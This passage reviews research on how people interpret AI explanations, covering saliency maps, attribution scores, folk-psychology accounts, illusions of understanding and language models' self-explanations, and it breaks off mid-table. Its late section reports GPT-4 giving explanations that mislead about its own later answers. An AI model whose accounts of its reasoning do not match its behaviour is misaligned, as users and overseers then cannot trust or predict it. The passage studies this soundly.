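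They tested their choices against alternatives. A version that added up the differences between the maps pixel by pixel predicted people's answers slightly less well, and so did one with a likelihood that rises and then falls as similarity increases. The second comparison is a weak test of Shepard's law, because that alternative treats a similarity of 0.2 exactly like one of 0.8. Its worse fit shows that people respond more to maps that match their own, but a straight-line decline might have fit just as well as the exponential.

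### Two experiments with pictures

The theory grew out of an earlier experiment on projection. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) told 631 online workers that a robot had learned to classify images but sometimes made mistakes. Each worker saw 150 pictures and guessed which of two labels the robot had chosen for each. The robot was ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and it had mislabeled 100 of the pictures. The workers received no feedback, so they could not learn this.

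Bayesian teaching, the method in the title, treats an explanation as a lesson. A program simulates a learner, tries sets of examples on it, and looks for those that lead the learner to the network's actual answer. The simulated learner was built on the same network as the classifier, and each lesson had four pictures, two for each label. The researchers counted a set as helpful if it led the learner to give the network's answer a probability above 80%. They made saliency maps in a similar way, with pixels in place of pictures, by covering parts of each picture with 1,000 random masks and averaging the masks, giving more weight to those that left the network confident in its answer.

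The 2022 experiment used 89 pictures, 59 of which ResNet-50 had misclassified. Forty-one people guessed the network's label from the picture alone, and 46 also saw a saliency map. Yang and colleagues used the average guess of the people without maps as the prior. They got the maps that people would have drawn by asking another 137 people to outline the important regions, 65 for the true label and 72 for the false one. They adjusted only the decay rate to fit the answers of people who saw maps.

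The table shows simulation accuracy in both experiments. For the 2021 experiment, it compares workers who saw no explanation with workers who saw both maps and helpful examples.

| | Network wrong | Network right |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, no explanation | 33% | 85% |
| 2021, maps and examples | 44% | 79% |
| 2022, no explanation | 33% | 86% |
| 2022, maps | 47% | 83% |

In both experiments, explanations helped people predict the network's mistakes but made them slightly worse at predicting its correct answers. Even with maps, people missed more than half of the mistakes. The effect also varied a lot between pictures. In 2022, predictions were worse with maps on 33 of the 89 pictures.

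In the 2021 experiment, adding example pictures made no significant difference overall. But when the network was right, helpful examples led to better predictions than randomly chosen ones. Examples were most useful for categories that people didn't know well, such as two breeds of terrier. A person who can't tell the breeds apart has no clear expectation to compare a map with, but can still check which examples the picture resembles.

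The 2022 model predicted people's answers well. When the pictures were ranked by how accurately the model expected people to predict the network, the order nearly matched a ranking by people's actual accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.86). Yang and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, and the correlation overstates the support for the model's account of how people read the maps. Much of the variation between pictures comes from whether the network was right, which already made a large difference before anyone saw a map, so a model that ignored the maps and repeated the prior would probably have a high correlation too. In a planned comparison, which is better evidence, the full model predicted people's answers significantly more accurately than the prior did, though by a small margin.

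### Did the maps inform people or just make them doubtful?

Maps could produce the pattern in the table even if nobody interpreted them. If seeing any map makes people less sure that the network is right, they will choose the false label more often. That would raise their scores when the network is wrong and lower them when it is right.

The 2021 results look similar. Across all the conditions, maps cut the odds that people would predict the true label by about 35% when the network was wrong and 43% when it was right. People became more suspicious of the network, but their suspicion didn't rise more for the pictures it had mislabeled.

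The 2022 results are more favorable to the theory. Maps reduced predictions of the true label by 14 percentage points when the network was wrong and by 3 when it was right. The model predicted drops of 12 and 2 points without information about which pictures the network had mislabeled. General doubt wouldn't explain this difference. But the experiment lacked an obvious control, a group that saw maps belonging to other pictures, which would show how much of the change depends on what the map highlights. Colin and colleagues included a similar control in their study of huskies and foxes.

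Another problem is that the two sets of drawings may differ partly because people were answering different questions. The instructions for the true label told people to enclose the object, while those for the false label told them to enclose the regions they believed the robot had attended to.

### Projection or faith in the machine?

Yang and colleagues say that people expect the network to see what they see. Alternatively, people may simply expect an AI to be accurate. They would then also predict "toaster" for a picture of a toaster, because that is the right answer.

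The 2022 experiment can't distinguish the two explanations, because the researchers measured the prior instead of deriving it from projection. People in the control group predicted 73% of the time that the network would choose the true label, and the model uses their guesses whatever the reason for them. Projection matters more to the likelihood, which depends on the maps people would have drawn.

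In the 2021 paper, Yang and colleagues use evidence about familiarity to support projection. Seven raters judged how easily they could tell each pair of categories apart. On the easier pairs, workers were better at predicting the network's correct answers and worse at predicting its mistakes. But people who trust the machine would also show this pattern, because they would predict the true label whenever they knew it, and they would know it more often for familiar categories. The researchers did not ask workers for their own answers and used the true label as a stand-in.

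There is evidence for both projection and faith in the machine. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people tend to overestimate an AI's performance relative to their own, which suggests more than projection. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants also rated ChatGPT above other people at mathematics, but they still expected it to struggle more on problems that people find hard, which faith in the machine alone wouldn't explain.

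A direct test would ask people which label they would choose for each picture and how likely the network is to be right. People who project should doubt the network on pictures they find difficult. Those who trust the network should remain confident in it even when they can't say which label is correct.

What a user needs to learn depends on which mistaken belief they hold. Learning the network's error rate could correct a user who thinks it is nearly always right, but a user who thinks it sees as a person does would need to know for which pictures its answers differ from a person's.

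### How the choice of pictures affects the average

Across all 89 pictures in the 2022 experiment, maps raised simulation accuracy by 8 percentage points. This figure depends on the researchers' decision to use so many pictures that the network got wrong. Maps added 14 points on mistakes and subtracted about 3 on correct answers, so for a network that is right a share a of the time,

average gain = 14(1 − a) − 3a

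The gain from maps disappears when the network is right about 82% of the time. With a network that is right 95% of the time, maps would lower simulation accuracy by about 2 points. By the same calculation, the full explanations in the 2021 experiment would stop helping when the network is right about 64% of the time, and would lower simulation accuracy by about 5 points when it is right 95% of the time.

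These are rough estimates. The 3-point drop could be due to chance. If it were really zero, the average benefit of maps would shrink as the network improved but never become a loss. The calculation also assumes that people would respond to each picture the same way if mistakes were rarer. Some of the misclassified pictures came from a collection assembled to fool image classifiers, and mistakes in ordinary use may be easier or harder to spot.

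Maps can still be useful even if the average is lower. A radiologist might accept doubting a few correct readings to catch one more mistake. But an 8-point gain on a test in which two-thirds of the answers are wrong is weak evidence of how well maps would help people predict a reliable system.

### Learning from remembered cases

Yang and colleagues' formula treats every picture as if it were the first, so it can't describe learning. But Colin and colleagues' participants predicted the husky classifier's outputs better after studying its maps, even when the maps were no longer visible, so they must have remembered something from earlier pictures.

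*Renewing the respect for similarity* extends Shepard's law to learning in which someone in a new situation recalls what happened in similar situations and uses it to anticipate what will happen next. In instance-based learning, a psychological theory, people likewise decide by recalling similar cases. *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) uses this theory to model how people understand explanations of decisions about tabular data.

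The researchers began by listening to people. They had 20 university students think aloud while predicting a classifier's output from five facts about each case, such as a wine's acidity and alcohol content. Some students saw signed scores, shown as colored bars that indicate which of two labels each fact favors and how strongly. Others saw unsigned scores, which show how strongly a fact supported the output but not which label that was, and which leave out the facts that counted against it. Some students saw no scores. (Each student tried two of the three versions.)

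Rawshan and colleagues identified four strategies. The last column of the table shows how common each was in a later experiment with a larger group, when people could see unsigned scores.

| Strategy | What the person does | Share of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up | Decides which label each fact favors and weighs the scores against each other | 37–39% |
| Matching on highlighted facts | Recalls cases with similar values for the facts that score highest in this case | 18–37% |
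| Matching on a fixed few facts | Picks facts that seem to matter in general, recalls similar cases and ignores the scores | 22–35% |
| Matching on the scores | Looks for patterns in the scores and ignores the facts themselves | 3–7% |

Students without scores used the third strategy, and all students with signed scores added them up. One of the latter chose a label because "there is more blue". Students with unsigned scores tried various approaches. One looked at whether "Vinegar Taint is more important than Alcohol", and another gave up on the scores because they "didn't really make sense".

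The model, also called CoAX, turns each strategy into a calculation. For the three that rely on matching, the weight of a remembered case is

weight = exp(−αd) / √t

where d is its distance from the new case, t is the time since the person saw it, and α sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. People forget cases whose weight from age alone is too low. The predicted chance of a label is the total weight of the remembered cases with that label, divided by the total weight of all the cases the person remembers.

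Suppose a loan officer is predicting the network's decision on a new applicant and remembers two earlier ones. The network refused a very similar applicant (d = 0.1) four cases ago and approved a less similar one (d = 0.3) in the last case. If α is 10, the refusal has a weight of exp(−1) / √4 = 0.18 and the approval has a weight of exp(−3) / √1 = 0.05. The refusal is older but has more weight because it is a closer match, so the officer puts the chance of a refusal at 0.18 / 0.23, or about 79%.

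The matching strategies differ in how they measure the distance between applicants. An officer who matches on a fixed few facts might always compare income and debts. One who matches on highlighted facts compares whichever facts have the highest scores for the current applicant. One who matches on the scores compares one applicant's score bars with another's.

Adding up works differently. If aᵣ is the size of the score for fact r, and yᵣ is +1 when the fact favors label 1 and −1 when it favors label 2, then

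chance of label 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−ζ Σ aᵣyᵣ))

where ζ sets how strongly the total affects the prediction. With signed scores, the color of each bar supplies yᵣ. With unsigned scores, the person has to work it out from remembered cases.

### Why signed and unsigned scores lead to different readings

In the loan example, suppose two people each earn 40,000 and apply at noon. The network approves the one with debts of 2,000 and refuses the one with debts of 18,000. Compared with a typical applicant's debts of 10,000, the first person's debts raise the score by 16 and the second person's lower it by 16. Signed scores give one applicant a long bar for approval and the other a long bar for refusal, but unsigned scores give both the same bar. An officer who compares applicants by their unsigned scores would conclude that the network treats these two alike, although it approved one and refused the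 other.

To find out how well people predict with each kind of score, Rawshan and colleagues ran an experiment with 335 online participants. Everyone was assigned to one of three subjects: income, forest type or wine quality. In each of two sessions they practiced on ten cases with feedback, then predicted the classifier's output on 18 cases with their scores and 18 without them. One group never saw scores at all. These are the average simulation accuracies:

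| | Income | Forest type | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed scores visible | 85.8% | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| Unsigned scores visible | 80.1% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| Signed scores removed | 79.7% | 56.6% | 66.7% |
| Unsigned scores removed | 73.7% | 58.6% | 69.1% |
| Never any scores | 68.4% | 58.0% | 61.3% |

For the forest and wine data, signed scores were clearly the most useful while people could see them. For income, the difference between signed and unsigned scores was not statistically significant. But on the forest data, accuracy fell from 94.7% to 56.6% when people could no longer see the scores, slightly below the accuracy of people who had never seen any.

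A person can work out the output by adding up the signed scores without learning the rule, such as why elevation matters or what counts as high. In the loan example, a long red bar for the late hour shows the officer that the hour pushed toward refusal this time, but the officer could add that bar to the total without noticing that the cutoff is 10 p.m.

The forest scores may have been especially easy to use this way because they came from SHAP, an attribution method whose scores add up exactly to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. The income and wine scores came from LIME, which only approximates the output. Rawshan and colleagues' simulations also fit this account. Their virtual participants predicted about equally well with signed scores however many practice cases they had seen, but without scores, they improved with practice.

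Rawshan and colleagues conclude that people who practiced with either kind of score kept an advantage after the scores disappeared, but their statistical comparisons support this only weakly. Of the six comparisons with people who had never seen scores, only one was significant, for unsigned scores on the wine data. People who had practiced with signed scores did 11 points better on the income data, so a real benefit is possible, but there was no sign of one on the forest data.

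When people could no longer see signed scores, between 32% and 65% of them, depending on the subject, still seemed to add up scores from memory. The others went back to matching on a few fixed facts, which Rawshan and colleagues interpret as relying too little on the explanation.

Among people shown unsigned scores, those who added them up did best. On all three subjects, they did significantly better than those who ignored the scores. Matching on highlighted facts was the second-best strategy for income and forests but worked poorly for wine, perhaps because LIME's simple approximation of the wine classifier was misleading.

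The ranking of strategies needs some caution. The researchers inferred each of the 335 participants' strategies from that person's 18 answers, without asking how they reasoned, and then used the same answers to measure success. Someone who got many answers right for any reason would therefore tend to match a successful strategy. The analysis of strategies also leaves out the roughly 14% of participants whose answers best fit random guessing. The researchers had already excluded 165 people who failed questions about how to read the display, so ordinary users may misread scores more often than these results suggest.

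### How well does CoAX fit?

Rawshan and colleagues compared how well CoAX and three standard machine-learning methods predicted each person's answers. CoAX came closest in all three conditions. But a model with more adjustable numbers can usually fit any data more closely, so they also used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for each adjustable number. Lower values are better.

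CoAX had a slightly better BIC than the best alternative for people with no scores (26.0 compared with 26.7) and with unsigned scores (25.8 compared with 27.0). For people with signed scores, CoAX (25.7) did worse than two alternatives, a method that looks up the nearest past cases (22.3) and a small neural network (21.3). The published table nevertheless shows CoAX's figure in bold as the best.

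The think-aloud sessions are still good evidence that people with signed scores were adding them up, and CoAX predicted their answers more closely than the neural network did before the penalty for adjustable numbers was applied. The published figures imply that the penalty counted about five such numbers for CoAX in this condition and about two for the neural network. Some of CoAX's numbers describe memory, which a person hardly needs for comparing red and blue bars.

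### Where the two models disagree

Yang and colleagues' model assumes that people already have expectations about the network and about what a sensible explanation would look like. CoAX assumes that they start with neither and learn everything from cases they have seen. Both models use an exponential curve to describe similarity, but people compare two explanations of the same picture in Yang and colleagues' model and two cases in CoAX.

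Each model suits the experiments behind it. Workers in the 2021 picture experiment knew what barns and terriers look like but never learned whether their predictions were right, so they could project their own knowledge but had no outcomes to remember. Rawshan and colleagues instead gave people feedback during practice, called the labels "Type 1" and "Type 2", and chose subjects that they hoped people would know little about. These experiments therefore can't show how much people rely on projection versus memory when both are available, as they would be for a loan officer with years of experience who sees the network's decisions every day.

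The models' predictions should differ most on a person's first prediction. With no remembered cases and no scores, CoAX has nothing to base a prediction on, while Yang and colleagues' Bayesian model predicts that the person will follow their own judgment. After many cases with feedback, CoAX has the advantage. A person who has repeatedly seen the network label toasters as quills should come to expect that error, but the Bayesian model won't account for this change unless researchers measure the prior again.

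The two theories should also lead to different predictions about explanations that seem odd. Suppose the bank shows a loan officer signed scores for a refused applicant, with a long red bar for the time of arrival. Under CoAX, an officer who adds up the bars gives this one its full weight, regardless of which feature it represents. Yang and colleagues have not tested their theory on tabular data, but if it applies there, the officer will compare the scores with the ones they would expect for a refusal. The bar for the time of arrival would match poorly, so the officer would give it less weight.

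An experiment could test this by showing two groups the same bars, with one bar renamed from "time of arrival" to "missed payments" for the second group. If people only add up the scores, both groups should make the same predictions. If they compare the scores with their own expectations, the second group should predict more refusals.

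## Why do users infer things that an explanation does not say?

The loan officer in the invented example read that a late application had lowered one applicant's score, and wrongly concluded that the network refuses everyone who applies after 10 p.m., a rule the attribution did not contain. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, argue that people make mistakes like this when an explanation leaves out something they need to make sense of behavior. If they are right, an explanation can mislead users even when it is perfectly faithful to the model.

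### The argument from missing parts

The argument starts from folk psychology, which treats a machine as an actor that takes in a situation and responds to it. Jacovi and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that crashes into a wall. The car was traveling at 50 km/h where the limit was 20, because debris on its camera had made the software misread the speed sign. It then hit a bump that it couldn't detect, left the road and crashed. A person who understands the accident knows four things about it:

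- the internal representation, or how the software saw the situation (it took the limit to be 50 km/h);
- the representation causes, which made the software see it that way (the sign, the camera and the debris);
- the external causes, which affected the outcome but not what the software saw (the bump);
- a contrast case, in which things go differently.

The contrast case can be imaginary, as in "with a clean camera, the car would have read the sign correctly," or it can be a real event, such as the car driving the same road last week with a clean camera, at 20 km/h, without incident.

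The next premise is that people who receive only some of these parts supply the others themselves, usually by imagining how they would have seen the situation. If the manufacturer reports only that there was debris on the camera, many people would assume that the car didn't detect the wall. If the manufacturer reports only that the software took the limit to be 50, they might blame a badly painted sign and expect the car to be safe once someone repaints it. Both reports are true, but either could leave people with false expectations about the car's next trip.

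Jacovi and colleagues assume that people see the AI as an actor, which not everyone does, but their argument doesn't depend heavily on this. Even people who think of a network as a mechanism have to guess what it was responding to if they want to predict its next output from an explanation of its last one.

### What common explanations leave out

A feature attribution shows which part of the input mattered, but not how the network represented it. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a program that labels the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, with the word "Mexican" highlighted. One reader may think the program is responding to a nationality and would treat "Indian" differently. Another may think it is responding to a type of food and would treat "fish" differently. The two readers will expect different results on later reviews, and the highlighting does not show which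 of them is right.

Concept explanations name what a network detected but don't show where. Methods such as TCAV look inside a network for signs that it has represented a concept people can name, such as whiskers. If a network labels a picture of a cat "carnivore" and the explanation is "whiskers", people will naturally look at the cat's whiskers. But the network may have mistaken long grass for whiskers, in which case it could make the same mistake with any animal in a meadow. Some of these methods also don't check whether the concept affected the output, and a network can represent whiskers without using them to choose the label.

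When an explanation shows a similar example from the training data, people can infer different things from it depending on the network's output. Suppose the network correctly labels a cat a carnivore and the explanation is a picture of a tiger. People will probably look for what cats and tigers have in common. If the network wrongly labels a lion a non-carnivore and the explanation is the same picture, they may look for a difference instead, such as the stripes.

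Explanations in words, such as "because it has whiskers", leave out the same things as concept explanations, and a humanlike voice may encourage people to fill the gaps with human reasoning. (The same problem arises with a language model's reasoning text.)

Jacovi and colleagues don't analyze counterfactual explanations separately, but their scheme also applies to them. The explanation "With debts of 11,000, the network would have approved the loan" gives a contrast case and a cause, but not how the network uses debts. An applicant could easily take 11,000 as the bank's limit, although the network would approve someone with debts of 33,000 and an income of 90,000.

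### Is it enough that nothing contradicts the mental model?

Jacovi and colleagues call an explanation successful if it gives a person a coherent mental model, which is one that further observations don't contradict. For example, someone who sees a ball disappear under a cup and believes it is still there has a coherent model, because they find the ball when they lift the cup. A simulation test checks for one kind of contradiction, a mismatch between a person's prediction and the system's final output.

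This definition doesn't require the explanation to be correct, because Jacovi and colleagues doubt that any explanation of a complex network could be both completely faithful and readable. They also point out that people accept one another's explanations without proof. In practice, someone looks for contradictions for a reasonable time and accepts the explanation if they find none. Jacovi and colleagues leave it to society or regulators to decide how long that time should be.

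A coherent mental model can still be false. A refused applicant sees only one decision, which is consistent with almost any belief about the network. A loan officer sees thousands of decisions, but a false belief, such as the earlier one about phone applications, can fit all of them unless they include a case where it leads to a wrong prediction.

Jacovi and colleagues propose making explanations interactive, so that people can try contrast cases and revise their mental models when a prediction fails. This would help an officer who already suspected that the time of day mattered, but one who had never thought of it would have no reason to vary it.

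Coherence is a sensible standard for someone who only needs to predict how a system will behave in ordinary use. But it is too weak for a court deciding whether a bank refused a loan for an unlawful reason, because a false account of the reason could fit every decision the court examines.

### What people expect from an explanation

People learn what to expect from explanations mostly by explaining things to each other. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He found that everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social, none of which describes a list of feature scores well.

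Explanations are contrastive because people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. As the philosopher Peter Lipton argued, such questions can be easier to answer than a plain "why?" because the answer needs to cover only the difference between the two cases (*Explainable AI*, 2017).

Suppose the refused applicant has a sister with the same income and debts who applied at noon. Her score was 42 − 30 = 12, so the network approved her loan. If the applicant asks "Why me and not my sister?", the only reason is the late hour. But the attribution gives the debts and the hour −10 each, which is correct for a comparison with a typical applicant, not with the sister. An applicant who takes these scores as the answer will conclude that the debts were half the reason, although the sister's were just as high.

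Philosophers disagree about whether causal explanations are always contrastive. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), David-Hillel Ruben doubts that they are, and thinks that traditional theories could accommodate it if they were. The applicant would misread the scores whether or not Ruben is right.

A contrastive explanation also differs slightly from a counterfactual one, because it explains the difference between two outcomes ("Why treatment P rather than Q?"), as *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) points out. When only two outcomes are possible, as with the loan, the distinction is less clear.

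In everyday explanations, people pick one or two causes out of a great many. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) repeats a philosophers' example about flowers that died because nobody watered them. The gardener and the Queen of England could both have saved them, but only the gardener's failure seems to explain their death. Nobody knows how to automate this choice of causes in general. Readers given a full list of scores have to choose for themselves, and may well pick whichever cause sounds most sensible, such as the debts. If they see only the top two scores, they could think that nothing else matters.

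Miller also found that statistics make unsatisfying explanations unless they come with a cause. If the bank said that late-night applicants default more often, many people would want to know why, and might decide that such applicants are desperate or careless, even though the network contains no such theory.

Finally, people explain things as part of a conversation and adapt what they say to what they think the other person believes. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that listeners assume a speaker is telling them what is relevant and as much as they need. If a bank clerk says "it was your debts", the applicant can reasonably infer that nothing else was seriously wrong. The applicant may draw the same inference from software that prints the largest score, even though the software has made no judgment about what the applicant needs to know. This is probably the simplest reason why people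 infer more than an explanation says. However, Miller's evidence is mostly about people explaining things to other people, so how far they expect the same of a machine needs separate study.

### Evidence that people add to explanations

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people take highlighted text at face value. They showed 50 online workers 150 sentences from reviews, with each word shaded red according to how much it had supposedly influenced an AI. The workers rated one word in each sentence from 1 to 7 for its importance to the AI. The shading was random, but it was the only information they had about the AI, so nothing else should have affected their ratings.

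The shading had by far the largest effect on workers' ratings, but they also gave higher ratings to words with a strongly positive or negative meaning, apparently because they mixed in how important the words seemed to them. One worker gave a period only a 3, despite its red shading, because they couldn't see why a period would matter. Jacovi and colleagues' argument requires only that people add missing information, but these workers also reinterpreted information that was on the screen.

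Ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters. This effect is probably visual, since a longer word has a larger colored box, and it disappeared when Schuff and colleagues replaced the shading with bar charts. They found effects of word length again with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and with 60 people and scores from a real attribution method. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced the word-length effect with sentences from Wikipedia. The effect of emotional words is better evidence that people add their own judgment, but it is less certain because it was not significant in the experiment with real scores.

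People may also overestimate how much an explanation has taught them. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. In Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil's original research, people thought they understood everyday devices until they had to explain how they worked. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same illusion in people using SHAP scores. The AI predicted the risk that borrowers on a fictional lending platform would default. It used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, rather than a deep network.

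Participants explored a table of loan requests, colored to show how each fact had raised or lowered the predicted risk. They wrote an account of how the AI worked, predicted its output on eight questions, and saw how they had done. After each step, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. 107 crowd workers did this alone, and 40 other people did it with a supervisor on a video call.

| Average rating of own understanding | Working alone | Supervised |
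|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without scores | 4.33 | not asked |
| After exploring the scores | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing an account | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After answering the test questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

On average, people working alone answered 2.7 of the eight questions correctly, and supervised people answered 2.9. Guessing would have given 1.9. So they may have learned something from the scores, but much less than their ratings suggest.

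The study is weaker evidence that explanations cause the illusion. The crowd workers already rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any scores, so the explanations added only about 0.4 points. No group took the test without explanations. Writing an account lowered the ratings in the original research, but it didn't significantly lower them among the crowd workers. The later drop might just be a reasonable reaction to a bad result.

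Six of the supervised participants thought aloud, and their comments show what people add to an explanation. One decided that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, and missed that another fact about the borrowers also mattered. Some assumed that each additional dependent would push the risk in the same direction, and judged the AI illogical when they found exceptions. These participants could keep their mental models by blaming the AI, whereas Jacovi and colleagues hope that contradictions will lead people to revise them.

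### Does training in AI help?

In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) examined whether knowing more about AI changes what people read into an explanation. They compared 96 students taking a university AI course with 83 people who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Everyone watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots moved identically and differed only in how they "thought out loud". One gave reasons for its moves, another only announced them ("I will move right"), and the third displayed unlabeled numbers.

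The numbers were the values that the robots' shared program had learned for each available move. The program picked the move with the highest value. A person who knew this could see which move the program would pick, but not why.

Both groups read too much into the numbers, in different ways. The AI students ranked the robot with numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves, although they found it harder to understand. Many thought the numbers would help them debug the robot, even though they didn't know what the numbers meant. Only a few worked out the meaning. Some people without AI training took their confusion as a sign of the robot's intelligence. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." On average, though, this group did not rank any robot as clearly more intelligent than the others.

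Participants had to rank the robots without ties, so the rankings could exaggerate slight preferences. But the students' comments suggest that training changed what they inferred without making them more careful. They had learned that numbers are useful for diagnosing programs, and they assumed this was true of numbers that were of little use.

Professionals can also accept explanations too readily. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 about their use of two explanation tools, including SHAP. According to Chromik and colleagues, even these users took the tools' charts at face value and failed to use them effectively to find problems in the data or the model.

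Experience with other AI systems can even hinder understanding. Druce and colleagues recruited people with 50 to 100 hours of practice at the strategy game StarCraft II to play alongside an AI. Some described simple behavior, such as attacking the nearest enemy, in terms of goals, beliefs and tactics. One said the AI was "scared of the big enemies". Others understood a correct explanation of the AI's failures but rejected it because no human would fail that way.

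### Behavior with no meaningful explanation

So far, we have assumed that there is a true account of the network's behavior that people would find meaningful if the explanation included it. Druce and colleagues came to doubt this while working with an agent that played Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers new ground on a board while avoiding enemies.

The reinforcement-learning agent had learned to finish most or all of the first level. It would approach an enemy and turn away at the last moment, as if dodging. The researchers wanted their software to produce explanations such as "It went west to avoid the enemy, and would have kept going if the enemy hadn't been there." But the software couldn't produce sensible ones, because the agent didn't react consistently when the researchers changed the situation.

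After a lot of debugging, Druce and colleagues began to suspect that the problem was in the agent. They removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited, and moved the player to new positions. Each time, the agent's score fell sharply, even when there were no enemies left. It had memorized good moves for the situations it usually met and had no general rule for choosing among them. They call its actions "fundamentally unexplainable" and compare it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script calls for it, but has no idea what the character would do in a scene outside the script.

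This is a problem for Jacovi and colleagues' advice to supply every missing part. A full explanation of the dodge would include how the agent represented the enemy, but this agent may have had no stable representation of enemies. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that many networks don't represent things as symbols, which makes it harder to guess correctly what they represent.

Druce and colleagues themselves say that agents don't have to be like this. All the learning algorithms they tried did badly when the test differed from the training, but more varied training helped. They trained agents on 10,000 variants of CoinRun, a game with many different levels. Agents trained with the type of algorithm used for Amidar could handle about 80% of new variants, and those trained with another algorithm could handle 90%. An agent that behaves consistently in new situations might at least suit the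 kind of explanation they wanted.

One could also reply that "it memorized its moves" is an explanation. Anyone can understand it and use it to predict, correctly, that the agent will fail when the board changes. The agent lacks a meaningful reason for each move, but the general explanation is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on the agent.

Druce and colleagues had more success with StarCraft II. They built faults into the AI, such as failing whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. After guided practice with explanations, people understood the AI better and scored more points with it. Some used their own units to lure enemies out of the area where it failed. But each planted fault followed a rule short enough to state in a sentence. The study shows that people can give up a wrong mental model when there is a simple rule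 to learn, but it doesn't establish how often trained networks have such rules.

Consistent behavior doesn't guarantee a meaningful explanation, because a network might work well in new situations by using patterns that have no name in any human language. Druce and colleagues give the example of a vision system that fails to detect a pedestrian. People would like to hear that it would have worked if the pedestrian had worn brighter clothes, but the system receives only pixels, and translating between pixels and clothes can produce false conclusions.

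In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, Sarkar accepts that explanations may never become able to account for the complexity of models, but thinks this matters less than it seems because a model and its explanation can be useful even when incorrect. That is harder to accept when people can't tell which explanations to doubt. An attribution method would have produced scores for each of the Amidar agent's moves, and if the enemy's position had scored highly, most people would have concluded that the agent was dodging.

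## Do a language model's own explanations help people predict it?

A language model can explain an answer in the way a person would. In the invented loan example, the model explained that the applicant's debts were high and that two years was a short employment record. Most readers would then expect the model to be more likely to approve someone with ten years in a job. People treat one another's reasons this way. If a loan officer gave a short employment record as the reason for a refusal and then ignored a long one, we would suspect the officer of hiding the real reason. A table of scores doesn't create this expectation, because people don't read it as a statement of principle.

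A language model's self-explanations encourage folk psychology, the habit of explaining behavior through beliefs and intentions, more than scores do, and reasoning text may encourage it most. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) points out that reasoning text often resembles a person deliberating, with phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence, I revise that assumption". Many users never see the full text. The program may show them a summary by a smaller model, or only a label such as "evaluating", which still suggests that the model is thinking.

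Lack and colleagues argue that anthropomorphism makes it conceivable to hand a judgment over to a machine, and that people actually do so when they also think the machine knows more than they do. They don't think seeing a mind is enough by itself, because humans have minds and we still wouldn't ask most of them to calculate a drug dose. The researchers also expect the combination to make people overgeneralize, for example by assuming that a system that detects pneumonia on chest scans is good at diagnosis in general. The ability model makes a similar prediction.

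This is a conceptual argument without participants, so it can't show how often reasoning text has these effects. The closest evidence Lack and colleagues cite is an earlier study of medical AI that used other kinds of explanation. When an explanation conflicted with known medical facts, some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

### Treating an explanation as a commitment

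*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen et al., 2023) brought the counterfactual test to language models by measuring whether they behave as their explanations would lead people to expect. For example, GPT-4 answered yes when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. Anyone who read this would expect it to answer yes again when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there. GPT-4 answered no, so its explanation was misleading about its own behavior, even though it was sensible about Casablanca.

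Annotators had to decide whether each explanation logically implied an answer to a new question, and they could fill gaps with common knowledge. From "omnivores can use chopsticks", for instance, they could infer that the model would answer that pigs can use chopsticks, because they knew pigs are omnivores. A model that got this fact about pigs wrong would fail the test even if its answer was consistent with its explanation. Chen and colleagues accepted this because checking the model on every such fact would take too long.

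On yes-or-no trivia questions, the annotators' inferences matched the models' answers 77% to 84% of the time, depending on the model and whether it wrote the explanation before or after its answer. The order made no clear difference. Nobody made predictions without explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations contributed.

The test did detect bad explanations. When Chen and colleagues made models justify answers the models had not chosen, the match fell from 83% to 38%. But how plausible people found an explanation had almost no correlation with how well it predicted the model (about 0.02). Annotators' plausibility ratings did correlate with one another (about 0.38), so disagreement among annotators doesn't explain the near-zero correlation. The researchers conclude that training models to produce explanations people approve of may not make the models any easier to predict.

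### A small gain in accuracy and a large one in confidence

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without the model's explanation. Hong and Roth recruited 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. Each volunteer saw a trivia question with GPT-4's answer and predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question. In a second phase, they saw the same material with GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

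Explanations raised people's accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4% and their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38, on a scale where 3 meant "moderately confident" and 4 meant "confident". Even with explanations, people got over a third of the answers wrong.

The researchers produced the follow-up questions in seven ways. Three used language models, and the other four each changed one aspect of the original question.

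| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
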